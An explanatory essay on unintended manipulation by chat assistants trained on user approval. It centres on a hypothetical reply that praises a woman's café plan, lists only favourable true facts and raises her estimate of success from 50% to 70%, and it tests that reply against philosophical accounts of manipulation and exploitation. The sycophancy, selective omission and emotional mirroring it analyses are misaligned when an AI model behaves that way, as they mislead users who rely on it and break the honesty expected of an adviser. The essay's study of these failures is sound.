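# Unintended Manipulation and Exploitation of Users' Beliefs by AI Systems

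## What is the problem, and what do its terms mean?

Unintended manipulation is a possible side effect of training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to give replies that people approve of. People sometimes approve of a reply because it flatters them or confirms what they already think, so this training can produce an assistant that leaves its users with worse beliefs than they started with, though nobody at the company wanted that. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether "manipulation" and "exploitation" are fair names for this.

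Suppose a woman plans to put her savings into a café. She thinks it has a 50% chance of lasting two years and asks an AI assistant for its view. The assistant praises the plan and lists facts in its favour, for example that the street is busy on weekdays and the nearest competitor has just closed. These facts are all true, but the assistant leaves out the facts against the plan, which it could have supplied just as easily. By the end of the conversation, she thinks the chance is 70%. Nobody at the company that made the assistant wanted her to be more optimistic than the evidence supports, but users rate this kind of reply highly.

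AI companies say they don't want their models to give replies like this one. Anthropic, in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, writes that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster reliance that goes against a person's real interest. OpenAI (2025), in the October edition of its Model Spec, the published rulebook for its models, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways of steering. OpenAI also counts it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands. The café reply was selective in this way, but it fits the words "agenda" and "deliberate" less well. Both imply a purpose, and it is unclear that anyone or anything had one in leaving out the bad news.

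### Harm, wrong and blame

Three questions about the café tend to run together. Did the reply harm her? Did it manipulate or exploit her? Does anyone deserve blame?

Harm concerns what happens to her, and she could suffer two kinds. Financial harm depends on how the café does. If it lasts ten years, she loses no money. Epistemic harm is damage to a person's beliefs, to how confident she is in them, or to her ability to find things out. If the missing facts would have brought her back to 50%, she is 20 percentage points too confident when the conversation ends, whether or not the café succeeds. She may sign a longer lease as a result.

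*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic harm" a little differently, to mean how badly a reply breaks the norms of honest inquiry. Its scale runs from mildly softening the truth to directly reinforcing unsupported beliefs. The scale rates the reply rather than its effect on the reader. It helps to keep these two measurements separate, because a very bad reply can leave a sceptical reader unaffected, while a mildly slanted one can do a trusting reader serious harm.

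Whether the reply manipulated her depends on how it influenced her. If the assistant had given a balanced account that accidentally included an out-of-date rent figure, and she had ended up at the same 70%, the damage to her beliefs would be the same, but we would naturally call it a mistake. Manipulation can also occur without harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. She is better off as a result, but it seems plausible that he should have used an honest method if he could. According to the entry, few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

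Whether behavior is manipulative is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it. Small children sometimes behave in ways that adults would call manipulative, before they are old enough for complicated intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their age makes them less blameworthy, but the description still applies. Blame is even harder to assign with an AI assistant. The software that produced the café reply may not be the kind of thing that can be blamed at all, and the people who built it never saw the woman's question, though that doesn't excuse them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) speak of a system's "intent" but add that designers remain responsible for making the system safe.

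### Kinds of influence

Persuasion means influencing someone by showing them reasons they can weigh for themselves. An adviser who went through the café's likely takings, the rent and the record of similar businesses nearby would be using persuasion, even if they hoped for a particular answer. Coercion means influencing someone by force or threats. The café reply contains no threats, so it is not coercive.

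A working definition of manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that leads its target to judge or choose badly, though the exact definition is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. Epistemic manipulation is manipulation of a person's beliefs, confidence or inquiry. The café reply is an example, if it counts as manipulation at all.

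The reply could be manipulative even though every fact in it was true. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% fatality rate. The two statements are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to ask whether a surgeon who picks the wording for its effect is manipulating the patient. It raises a similar worry that accurate advertising might manipulate people through the choice of which facts to present. The café reply relies on the same kind of choice.

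Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person, often through a weakness or dependence, so someone must gain from it. In the café case, the gain is small and easy to miss. It might be a good rating or a customer who comes back next week with another question.

People also use AI to deceive on purpose. Criminals generate messages that trick their targets into sending money, and political groups generate propaganda. These cases are serious, but they pose a different problem because a person chose to deceive and used the AI system to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates this malicious use from the unintended manipulative effects of products that developers have tuned to hold users' attention. Carroll and colleagues make the same distinction, and set deliberate use aside partly because earlier researchers had already studied it at length. The café example belongs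 with the unintended effects.

### From approval to a training target

An optimisation target is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to increase, such as user approval or the time people spend in an app. Developers can rarely optimise directly for what they care about. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to the woman's question, for example, so developers use people's judgements as a stand-in. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls such preference data a "proxy signal".

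Preference training means training a model on such judgements. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two main steps of its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people choose between replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. A reward model is a second program that reads a reply and gives it a number, called the reward. Then the developers adjust the assistant so that preferred replies become more likely and the others less likely.

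The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If reply A has reward $r_A$ and reply B has reward $r_B$, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A wins half of the comparisons when the rewards are equal, about 73% when its reward is one point higher, and about 88% when its reward is two points higher.

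Suppose people compare two answers to the café question. One only praises the plan, and the other also gives reasons it might fail. If 73% of people prefer the first, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher. The score does not record why they preferred it. The answer may have been clearer or warmer, or it may have told them what they hoped to hear, in which case training will favour that too.

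Commercial training is more complicated than two steps. Before the reinforcement stage, developers usually train the model on examples of good replies, and the reward can combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-agreeable version of ChatGPT, lists some of the questions behind its signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. One signal in that version came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The relative weights matter because a signal for correctness can limit the effect of a signal for popularity. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, quoted in the Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, suggests the same.

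### Sycophancy and mirroring

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts warrant. To detect it, Anthropic checks whether its model is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit, and speaks frankly regardless of what the person wants to hear (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Many researchers have looked for sycophancy in false statements, where it is easiest to measure, but this approach would miss the café reply, which contains none. Li and colleagues propose a definition that would include it, with three conditions. The user must give some cue, by stating or implying a belief, a preference or a view of herself. The reply must shift towards that cue. The shift must also make the reply less honest or less rigorous, which can mean a missing correction, misplaced certainty or the omission of relevant alternatives.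 Politeness and warmth alone don't count, and neither does agreement that the evidence supports. The café reply meets all three conditions because the woman says she wants to open a café, and the reply favours her wish by leaving out the unfavourable facts. Li and colleagues offer this definition in a position paper, as an argument about where the line should fall.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that the research literature does not clearly separate sycophancy from personalisation, the ordinary practice of fitting a reply to the person who asked. The terminology also changes. Two researchers it cites called the behaviour "sycophancy" in an August 2024 draft and "agreeableness bias" by October.

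Mirroring is a broader and more neutral term. It means returning a user's own opinions, framing, mood or wording to them. It is harmless when, for example, an assistant answers a casual question casually. But in an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user confesses romantic feelings for the assistant, and the assistant claims to feel a special connection too. OpenAI marks this reply as a violation, faulting it for mirroring the user's emotion and suggesting an exclusive bond.

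The café reply is an odd case of mirroring. The assistant reflected the woman's enthusiasm and gave her reasons to trust it, rather than repeating her stated opinion of 50%.

### What "intent" may refer to

"Nobody intended it" sounds like one claim, but it can deny at least four different things.

"Unintended" may mean that the designers did not aim to harm anyone. That was true in the café case, where nobody at the company wanted the woman to lose her savings or misjudge her chances.

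"Unintended" may instead mean that the designers did not aim to influence users. Whether that is true is harder to say, because a company can want to change what people feel or do while wishing them well, as the makers of an app for giving up smoking do. The company behind the assistant presumably wanted the woman to be pleased with the reply and to come back. It had no view on how confident she should be about a café. So it aimed at one effect on her and also caused another. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement about the withdrawn version of ChatGPT, describes something similar when it says that attempts to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects".

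The denial may instead be about the software. Some AI systems may represent a goal internally and choose actions by how well they serve it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for which outcomes such a system intends. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he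 would still want the fire, so he foresaw the loss of the car as a side effect but did not intend it.

The test also works on the café example, if we assume the assistant's goal is a high rating. Suppose a balanced reply were guaranteed to leave the woman at 70% too. If it would then have earned as high a rating as the flattering reply, the purpose of the flattery was to make her that confident. If the flattering reply would still have earned a higher rating, because she enjoyed the praise for its own sake, her confidence was a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car.

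Finally, the system may have no goal at all, only a behaviour that training selected. Replies of a certain kind scored well, so training made them more likely, and the assistant now produces them without representing the woman's confidence or her rating. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the system had an incentive for this behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would raise its reward during training. A system with too little data or training may never learn a behaviour it has an incentive for, and learning one doesn't require a plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about far larger dangers, argues that psychological language can hide the mechanism in cases like this, and that goal-directed behaviour differs from conscious intention.

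We cannot tell from a single reply whether a goal or a habit produced it, but we might find out by changing the circumstances. A system that flatters the woman to win her approval should try something else once flattery stops working, whereas one that flatters her out of a habit left over from training would probably continue.

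## What separates persuasion from manipulation?

Philosophers wrote most definitions of manipulation with human manipulators in mind, and nearly all the definitions mention an intention. It is unclear whether anything like an intention was behind the café reply. But each definition also describes a way of influencing someone, so we can leave intention aside for now and ask whether the reply influenced the woman in that way.

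The usual method is to propose a definition and then search for counterexamples, which are cases that fit the definition without seeming manipulative or seem manipulative without fitting it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) warn in *Online manipulation* that this method relies on the intuitions of philosophers, mostly from rich Western countries, and that other people may not share them. Several of the objections below work only if the reader shares a philosopher's intuition about a particular case.

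### Getting around a person's reasoning

Many philosophers describe manipulation as influence that "bypasses" reason, whereas rational persuasion gives you something to think about. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people have feared, because a message too brief to notice could make you buy a drink without any thought.

Almost no influence in ordinary life bypasses a person's reasoning completely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone subjected to charm, exaggeration or a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. A literal bypass view would therefore exclude most of what people call manipulation. It would also exclude the café reply, since the woman read the facts and drew a conclusion from them.

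Broadening the view to cover every non-rational influence causes the opposite problem, because it then counts too much as manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing up for a job interview. Both are attempts to influence someone without argument, but people wouldn't normally call either one manipulative.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential alternative that defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition works well for misdirection and for wording that sways people without their noticing, but badly for guilt trips and nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month hides nothing, because his parents know what he wants and how he is trying to get it. Other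 philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intention needs to be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

The café reply's influence was partly hidden, because the woman could see the praise but not which facts the assistant had left out. She might easily have found out by asking "what could go wrong?", but she needed some reason to suspect that the first answer was one-sided, and a list of true, relevant facts gave her none. So the reply probably counts as hidden influence on her. It might not count for a user who knows that assistants tend to flatter people and who routinely asks for the other side.

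### Failing to track reasons

Other philosophers accept that manipulators engage their targets' reasoning, but add that manipulators make that reasoning worse. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that worsen a person's deliberation. Massimo Renzo (2025) describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. In Renzo's view, the manipulator relies on the target's ability to reason.

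Whether the café case is manipulation depends on which reasons count. If only the facts the woman had in front of her count, she responded to them well, since they favoured the café and she became more confident. If the facts that the assistant left out also count, her new estimate was 20 percentage points too high. Counting the omitted facts seems right here, because otherwise nobody could manipulate anyone by withholding evidence.

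Moti Gorin offers the most detailed account of this kind. He calls manipulation a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the definition that Cohen quotes, one person manipulates another by deliberately influencing them, without coercion, when any of these conditions holds:

- The influencer believes the target lacks sufficient reason to respond as the influencer wants.
- The influencer believes the target has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates the influencer.
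- The target's good reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless deliberately leads the target to act on some other reason.
- The influencer uses a means that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a framing effect (a change of wording that alters people's choices).

The condition about motives implies that someone can manipulate people with good arguments alone. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, works toward this conclusion through a series of cases. In one, a presidential candidate named Jones doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. Jones misleads them without bypassing their reasoning, because he relies on them to infer that he shares their outlook and deserves their vote.

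Suppose a politician misleads nobody. He argues soundly for a good policy, and voters who hear him have excellent reasons to support it. But he uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and he would have used unsound ones if the polls had favoured them. Under Gorin's definition he is manipulating the voters, because he is not motivated by their reasons for supporting the policy.

Many people will resist this verdict, since nothing seems to have gone wrong in the voters' thinking. Gorin supports the general point with a more extreme case. James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. James therefore gives Jacques the strongest arguments against God's existence, intending that Jacques will take his own life, and Jacques does. James has used Jacques's reasoning against him without impairing it. But the comparison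 with the politician is imperfect, because James wants his cousin to die and the politician wants only votes.

Cohen objects that only some ulterior motives make advice manipulative, and that Gorin's definition doesn't identify which. If people always act from self-interest, as many thinkers have believed, then nearly all good advice has a selfish motive, and calling all of it manipulation would be unhelpful. In one of Cohen's examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He tells her, truthfully, that she would meet people who could help her career, but he also hopes she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen doesn't think this is manipulation, but he thinks it would be if David knew Dina was attracted to him and approached her unasked with the same advice. Gorin's definition doesn't explain why it should matter who spoke first. Cohen also objects to the condition about unreliable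 means, because an encouraging pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either and isn't manipulation.

An assistant trained on approval is a little like the politician. It gives sound answers when they please people, and in the café case they did not. One way to check whether an influence tracks reasons is to ask whether it would have changed if the reasons had been different. If the café had been a hopeless idea, a reply chosen to please would still have praised it, so the reply fails to track reasons. Gorin's definition also requires the influencer to act deliberately, whereas Michael Klenk's indifference view requires only that manipulators choose their means without regard to whether those means reveal reasons.

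If users had preferred balanced answers, the same training would have produced a balanced reply. Under Gorin's condition about motives, that reply could also be manipulative, if the assistant has motives at all. This seems too strict, at least for judging a single conversation, because the woman would have had what she needed to decide for herself.

### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. On his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. He argued that manipulation is like lying, which gets someone to adopt a false belief, but involves a wider range of mental states. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and baseless jealousy.

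Claudia Mills (1995) has a similar view. She says a manipulator offers reasons they know are bad and disguises them as good ones. Anne Barnhill (2014) defines manipulation by its effect on the target and doesn't mention an attempt. For her, manipulation is directly influencing people so that their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states, typically in ways that are not in their interest.

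Barnhill's definition fits the café case best, because the reply drew the woman's attention away from relevant facts and left her more confident than the evidence supports, which does her no good. Noggle's 1996 definition fits only if the assistant was trying to have this effect. Mills's fits worst, because the listed facts were good reasons, though incomplete, and it is unclear whether the assistant knew its selection was misleading.

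Trickery theorists also disagree about how to judge whether a mental state is faulty. For Mills, and for Noggle in 1996, the influencer must regard it as faulty. Hanna argues that it must actually be faulty. The two standards usually give the same result for a human manipulator. They may give different results for software, which may have no opinion about the woman's confidence even though the evidence shows that she is too confident.

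The idea that manipulation is trickery does not explain nagging and emotional blackmail well, since neither has to give anyone a false belief. In a subtler case from Cohen, a beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives gladly because he believes in charity, wants to set an example, and can see that the beggar needs money more than the family needs chocolate. None of his beliefs or feelings is faulty, yet Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him.

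### Manipulating with true statements

People can manipulate one another without saying anything false. Cohen describes someone who asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". Everyone in the queue has to make copies, so this is no reason to let them go first, but Cohen reports research in which it worked as well as a real reason when the request was for five pages. He also describes someone who reports a blunder truthfully but waits a few sentences to name the culprit, knowing that the listener will by then be furious with an innocent colleague. His examples also include sincere flattery. If you know that compliments make someone eager to please you, you can manipulate her by praising her constantly, even if you only praise what you admire.

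The café reply combines praise with selective use of facts. Suppose the assistant knows three facts in favour of the plan and three equally important facts against it. If it lists only the favourable ones, each statement is true, but a reader who takes the list as a fair sample will wrongly believe that the evidence mostly favours the café.

It is less clear whether this is also deception. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes deception from other manipulation by how a false belief comes about. Deceivers give a person the wrong information to judge by, while other manipulators interfere with how the person judges, for example by fixing attention on some considerations and away from others. A drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue, knowing that people associate blue with calm, may lead customers to think them stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange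 pills. Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception, because colouring a pill blue is not a false statement.

Cohen also counts a statement as false if it is literally true but competent listeners would take it to imply something false. Someone who asks an adviser for an opinion and hears only good news will normally assume that the adviser knows of no serious bad news. On this reading, the café list conveyed a falsehood and so differs from the blue pills, although it might seem only to have directed the woman's attention. Cohen would still hesitate to call it deception, because he follows most writers in thinking deception requires an intention.

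### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in 1986, in a book on informed consent. They describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that he or she would be upset if the patient refused. The doctor hasn't convinced the patient that the drug is a good idea or forced the patient to take it. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Cases like this suggest a scale, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation in between.

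This account covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain as hidden influence or trickery. But it doesn't fit the café reply, which put no pressure on the woman. It would apply if the assistant acted hurt whenever she mentioned the rent.

The reply could still be manipulative even if it applies no pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. Cohen doubts that the scale works even for pressure. A gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes is coercing you. A bored millionaire who offers you a million dollars for the same shoes, to see what you will do, is at most manipulating you, even though you might find the money much harder to resist than the threat.

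### One definition or none

Some manipulation works by trickery and some by pressure, so the simplest solution is a definition that covers both. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. But joining two definitions with "or" doesn't explain why we use one word for both.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tried to explain what manipulative pressure and trickery have in common. He argued that manipulative pressure works only when its target acts against their own better judgement (akratically). For example, a man who has decided to stay at home might go out because his friend won't stop nagging, even though he still thinks he should stay. He makes a mistake in acting, whereas the victim of a trick makes a mistake in believing or feeling.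 Noggle therefore defined manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. He developed this definition into the Mistake Account in a 2025 book.

Cohen replies with an example. You and your partner are discussing whether to take the family camping, and you don't want to go. Your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You decide that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. You have made no mistake, and you saw exactly what was happening, but your partner still seems to have manipulated you.

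The café reply is an easier case for Noggle, because the woman ends up with a mistaken belief, an estimate 20 points too high. Her reasoning may not have been mistaken, though, since a careful person who saw the same list and had no reason to distrust it might have reached the same figure. The 2020 wording also requires an attempt, as Noggle's 1996 definition did.

Cohen's own solution is to give up the search for a definition. In Cohen (2025), *Manipulation*, a later chapter of the same book, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept. A cluster concept has a set of typical features, none of which is necessary, and a case is closer to the standard examples the more of them it has. He lists ten features, and the café reply has some of them:

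- **Clearly present.** The influence was not transparent, and it had a bad effect on its target.
- **Arguable.** The reply played on what she hoped to hear, which bears on two features: getting into the target's head and exploiting a psychological vulnerability. It partly subverted her rational control by giving her a slanted set of facts to weigh. It may have served the influencer, if a good rating counts as a benefit. She expected the reply to influence her, since she had asked for an opinion, but she did not expect it to be one-sided.
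- **Absent or unclear.** Nobody made her a pawn in a larger plan. The two remaining features concern the kind of intention and its strength, and there may have been no intention.

This makes the reply a borderline case, perhaps a fairly strong one for something that may involve no intention at all. An advantage of the cluster account is that it doesn't rule out software from the start, but it has no rule for how many features are enough or how much each one weighs. Cohen thinks we perceive manipulation rather than calculate it. If two people disagree about the café reply, they can use the list to find where they differ, but it may not help them settle the matter.

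The dispute is unresolved. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced a written debate between Noggle and Cohen for the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that it is often more useful to set the definition aside, identify the particular feature that makes people call an influence manipulative, and ask whether that feature is a problem. In the café case, the feature is that the assistant presented only the facts the woman would like.

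### Why manipulation is wrong

Calling the reply manipulative would not settle whether it was wrong. Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful, and Jongepier and Klenk describe Allen Wood's argument for this. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it manipulates people" is an informative answer. It would be much less informative if "manipulation" meant wrongful influence.

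Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that other considerations can cancel or outweigh the presumption. Cohen rejects the presumption. He counts many small social kindnesses, such as putting an insecure guest at ease, as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad.

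Philosophers who accept the presumption disagree about its source. One obvious candidate is harm. Harm doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so this explanation applies to the café reply whether or not a purpose lay behind it. But it applies equally to an honest error, such as the out-of-date rent figure. If harm were the only source, the selective reply would be no worse than an equally harmful error. Noggle's view, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, has the same strength and the same weakness. Critics of Noggle's view add that people often experience manipulation as a violation, while a mistake need not feel like one.

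Another explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Sarah Buss (2005) objects that a manipulator usually leaves the choice to the target, and depends on the target making it. She also thinks that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love tends to involve a good deal of it. Defenders can answer that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen. This answer fits the café case, because the woman freely chose to open a café that would last, and her inflated estimate makes that harder. Undermining autonomy in this way doesn't require a purpose either, but the out-of-date rent figure would again have had the same effect.

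Mills offers a different explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Her manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", choosing them for their effect rather than their merit, and so treats a person as a device to operate. In Renzo's Kantian version, the manipulator takes over someone's capacity to act for reasons and makes it serve the manipulator's ends. This captures why a slanted answer seems worse than an honest error. But of the explanations, it fits worst when nobody acts with a purpose, because a system without ends cannot use anyone as a means to them. The company has ends, but it never saw the user's question. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025) also denies that treating people as if they were machines always disrespects them.

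*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds a practical argument to the Kantian one: manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives. This argument only partly fits the café case. The woman knows how much she can afford to lose and how badly she wants to run her own business, and the assistant doesn't. But the assistant could have told her things she didn't know about the local market, and the complaint is entirely about its failure to do so.

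Patricia Greenspan (2003) argues that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms on which two parties deal with each other, and those terms vary between relationships. We expect a salesman to dwell on a car's good points, but an adviser to mention the bad ones. Someone can break such terms without meaning to. If people reasonably treat an assistant as an adviser, the café reply broke those terms, but the honest rent error arguably did not.

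Sophie Gibert (2023) goes further and argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right, never in itself. People can infringe rights by accident, as when a walker strays onto private land, so her view could apply to a reply that nobody intended. To apply it, we would have to name the right and give independent grounds for believing in it. A right not to be misled by an adviser one relies on is a plausible candidate. If the woman has such a right, we could criticise the reply without deciding whether it was manipulation.

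The table gives the verdict on the café reply under each account of what manipulation is, leaving aside whether anyone intended it.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Standard difficulty | Café reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It avoids the target's reasoning | Guilt trips leave people reasoning | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | The target is unaware of it and could not easily notice it | Nagging is obvious | Probably, for a user with no reason to suspect flattery |
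| Reason-tracking (Gorin, Hanna, Renzo) | It makes people respond worse to reasons, or ignores reasons | Which reasons count? | Yes, if the omitted facts count |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Mills, Barnhill) | It produces faulty beliefs, emotions or attention | The beggar in the chocolate shop | Yes for Barnhill, doubtful for Mills |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | It pushes people, short of coercion | Slanted wording exerts no pressure | No |
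| Mistake (Noggle 2025) | It works by inducing a mistake | The camping trip | Yes |
| Cluster (Cohen) | It has enough of ten typical features | No rule for how many are enough | Borderline |

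## What makes an influence exploitative?

To call the café reply exploitative is to say that somebody gained from it unfairly. Manipulation doesn't have to benefit the manipulator. Irving manipulated Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner and got nothing out of it. Exploitation also doesn't have to involve manipulation. A moneylender can charge a desperate family a ruinous rate while honestly explaining every term of the loan. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that some manipulation involves no exploitation, as part of his case that manipulation is not wrong in itself.

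Nora Berenstain uses "epistemic exploitation" for the demand that members of oppressed groups educate others about their oppression, not for gaining from someone's faulty beliefs, which the term might also seem to describe.

### Unfair advantage

Some exploitation harms its victim, as slavery does, and Allen Buchanan made harm part of his definition in 1985. Alan Wertheimer (1996) pointed out that exploitation can also benefit both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling water at $1,000 a bottle. If she would otherwise die of thirst, buying the water leaves her better off than if she had met nobody, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

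We can make both comparisons in the café case. If the woman had never asked the assistant, her estimate would have stayed at 50% instead of rising to 70%, but she would also have missed some useful facts and a pleasant conversation, so it is hard to say whether she lost or gained overall. If the assistant had given her a balanced reply, she would have had the useful facts without the inflated estimate. So it is easier to argue that the reply was unfair to her than that she would have been better off without one.

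It is hard to say what would make the water seller's price unfair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gains $999,000 from the deal and the seller gains about $1,000. She gets 99.9% of the benefit, so the problem can't be that the seller takes too large a share. Wertheimer defined a fair price as the one a competitive market would set if neither side was under undue pressure or knew things the other didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that profiting from knowing more isn't always unfair, since universities charge students for teaching them what they don't know. That objection doesn't extend to profiting from deception.

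Nobody negotiated terms for the café reply, but we can ask whether people who knew how the assistant chose its facts would accept the reply as a fair return for their subscription or business. Most people who wanted advice probably wouldn't.

Other philosophers start from the victim's vulnerability. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, says that to exploit a person is to use her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He thinks we usually regard this as wrong because we find it shameful to do and degrading to undergo, but he doesn't think it is wrong by definition.

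In a 1987 essay, Robert Goodin distinguished exploiting a person from exploiting a situation. A chess player who attacks a gap in her opponent's defence exploits the situation, which is acceptable because both players are trying to win. Exploiting a person, for Goodin, means "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". He bases this on a duty to protect the vulnerable, however they came to be vulnerable. The woman with the café was asking for help, so unlike a chess player, she had no reason to be on her guard.

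Goodin, quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also set four conditions under which one person's dependence on another is open to exploitation. The relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need what the stronger one supplies, the weaker party must depend on that particular supplier, and the supplier must be free to give or withhold it. The woman doesn't meet the third condition, since she could ask another assistant, a bank or someone who runs a café. A lonely person who confides only in one companion app comes much closer to meeting all four.

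### Using a weakness

An app for giving up smoking might show its users how many days they have gone without a cigarette. The counter works partly because people hate to break a streak, though a streak is not much of a reason in itself to avoid smoking. The makers influence their customers through this weakness and earn subscriptions from it, but they don't seem to wrong people who downloaded the app to quit. The same counter in a gambling app would use the same weakness, but it would be much more worrying because the company would gain from its customers' losses.

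Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both deception and the use of a weakness, and it doesn't require the manipulator to gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, he began with three methods: deception, pressure, and "playing on a supposed weakness". He then dropped pressure as a separate method because he decided it is manipulative only when it is aimed at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist.

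Rudinow's definition refers to a person's "supposed" weakness, which makes it hard to apply to software. Someone who flatters a vain colleague has an opinion about where the colleague is weak. Training can make a model flatter people because flattery tends to score well, even if nobody has formed an opinion about any particular user. The definition fits better if a model has learned to single out the users on whom flattery works, though even then it is unclear whether the model supposes anything about them.

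Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a strength, because they turn a person's capacity to respond to reasons against itself. "Strength" describes the café case better than "weakness" does. The woman's hopefulness made her less likely to ask what could go wrong, but she also read the list carefully and drew a sensible conclusion from it. Someone who had only skimmed it might have made a more accurate estimate.

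However, "exploit" in Renzo's account means something closer to "use". He applies it to manipulation for the target's own good, where the manipulator may gain nothing. His account also requires an intention. So we can't infer that someone took unfair advantage of the woman just because the reply influenced her through her reasoning.

### Would the influence survive correction?

Honest persuasion also depends on the hearer's trust and dispositions. Suppose the woman asks an accountant, who tells her how many similar cafés have closed. She can't check the figures, so she has to trust the accountant, and a dishonest one could easily use that trust to mislead her. Depending on trust is therefore not enough to make an influence exploitative.

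One possible test is whether the influence would still work if the hearer saw and corrected for the weakness it relies on. Similarly, Alan Strudler (2005) counts an influence as manipulative if it succeeds only because the target is unaware of how it works. *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Correcting for a weakness takes more than being aware of it. Parents may know that a teenager who wants a phone is wearing them down and still give in, though they would refuse if they could also correct for their tiredness.

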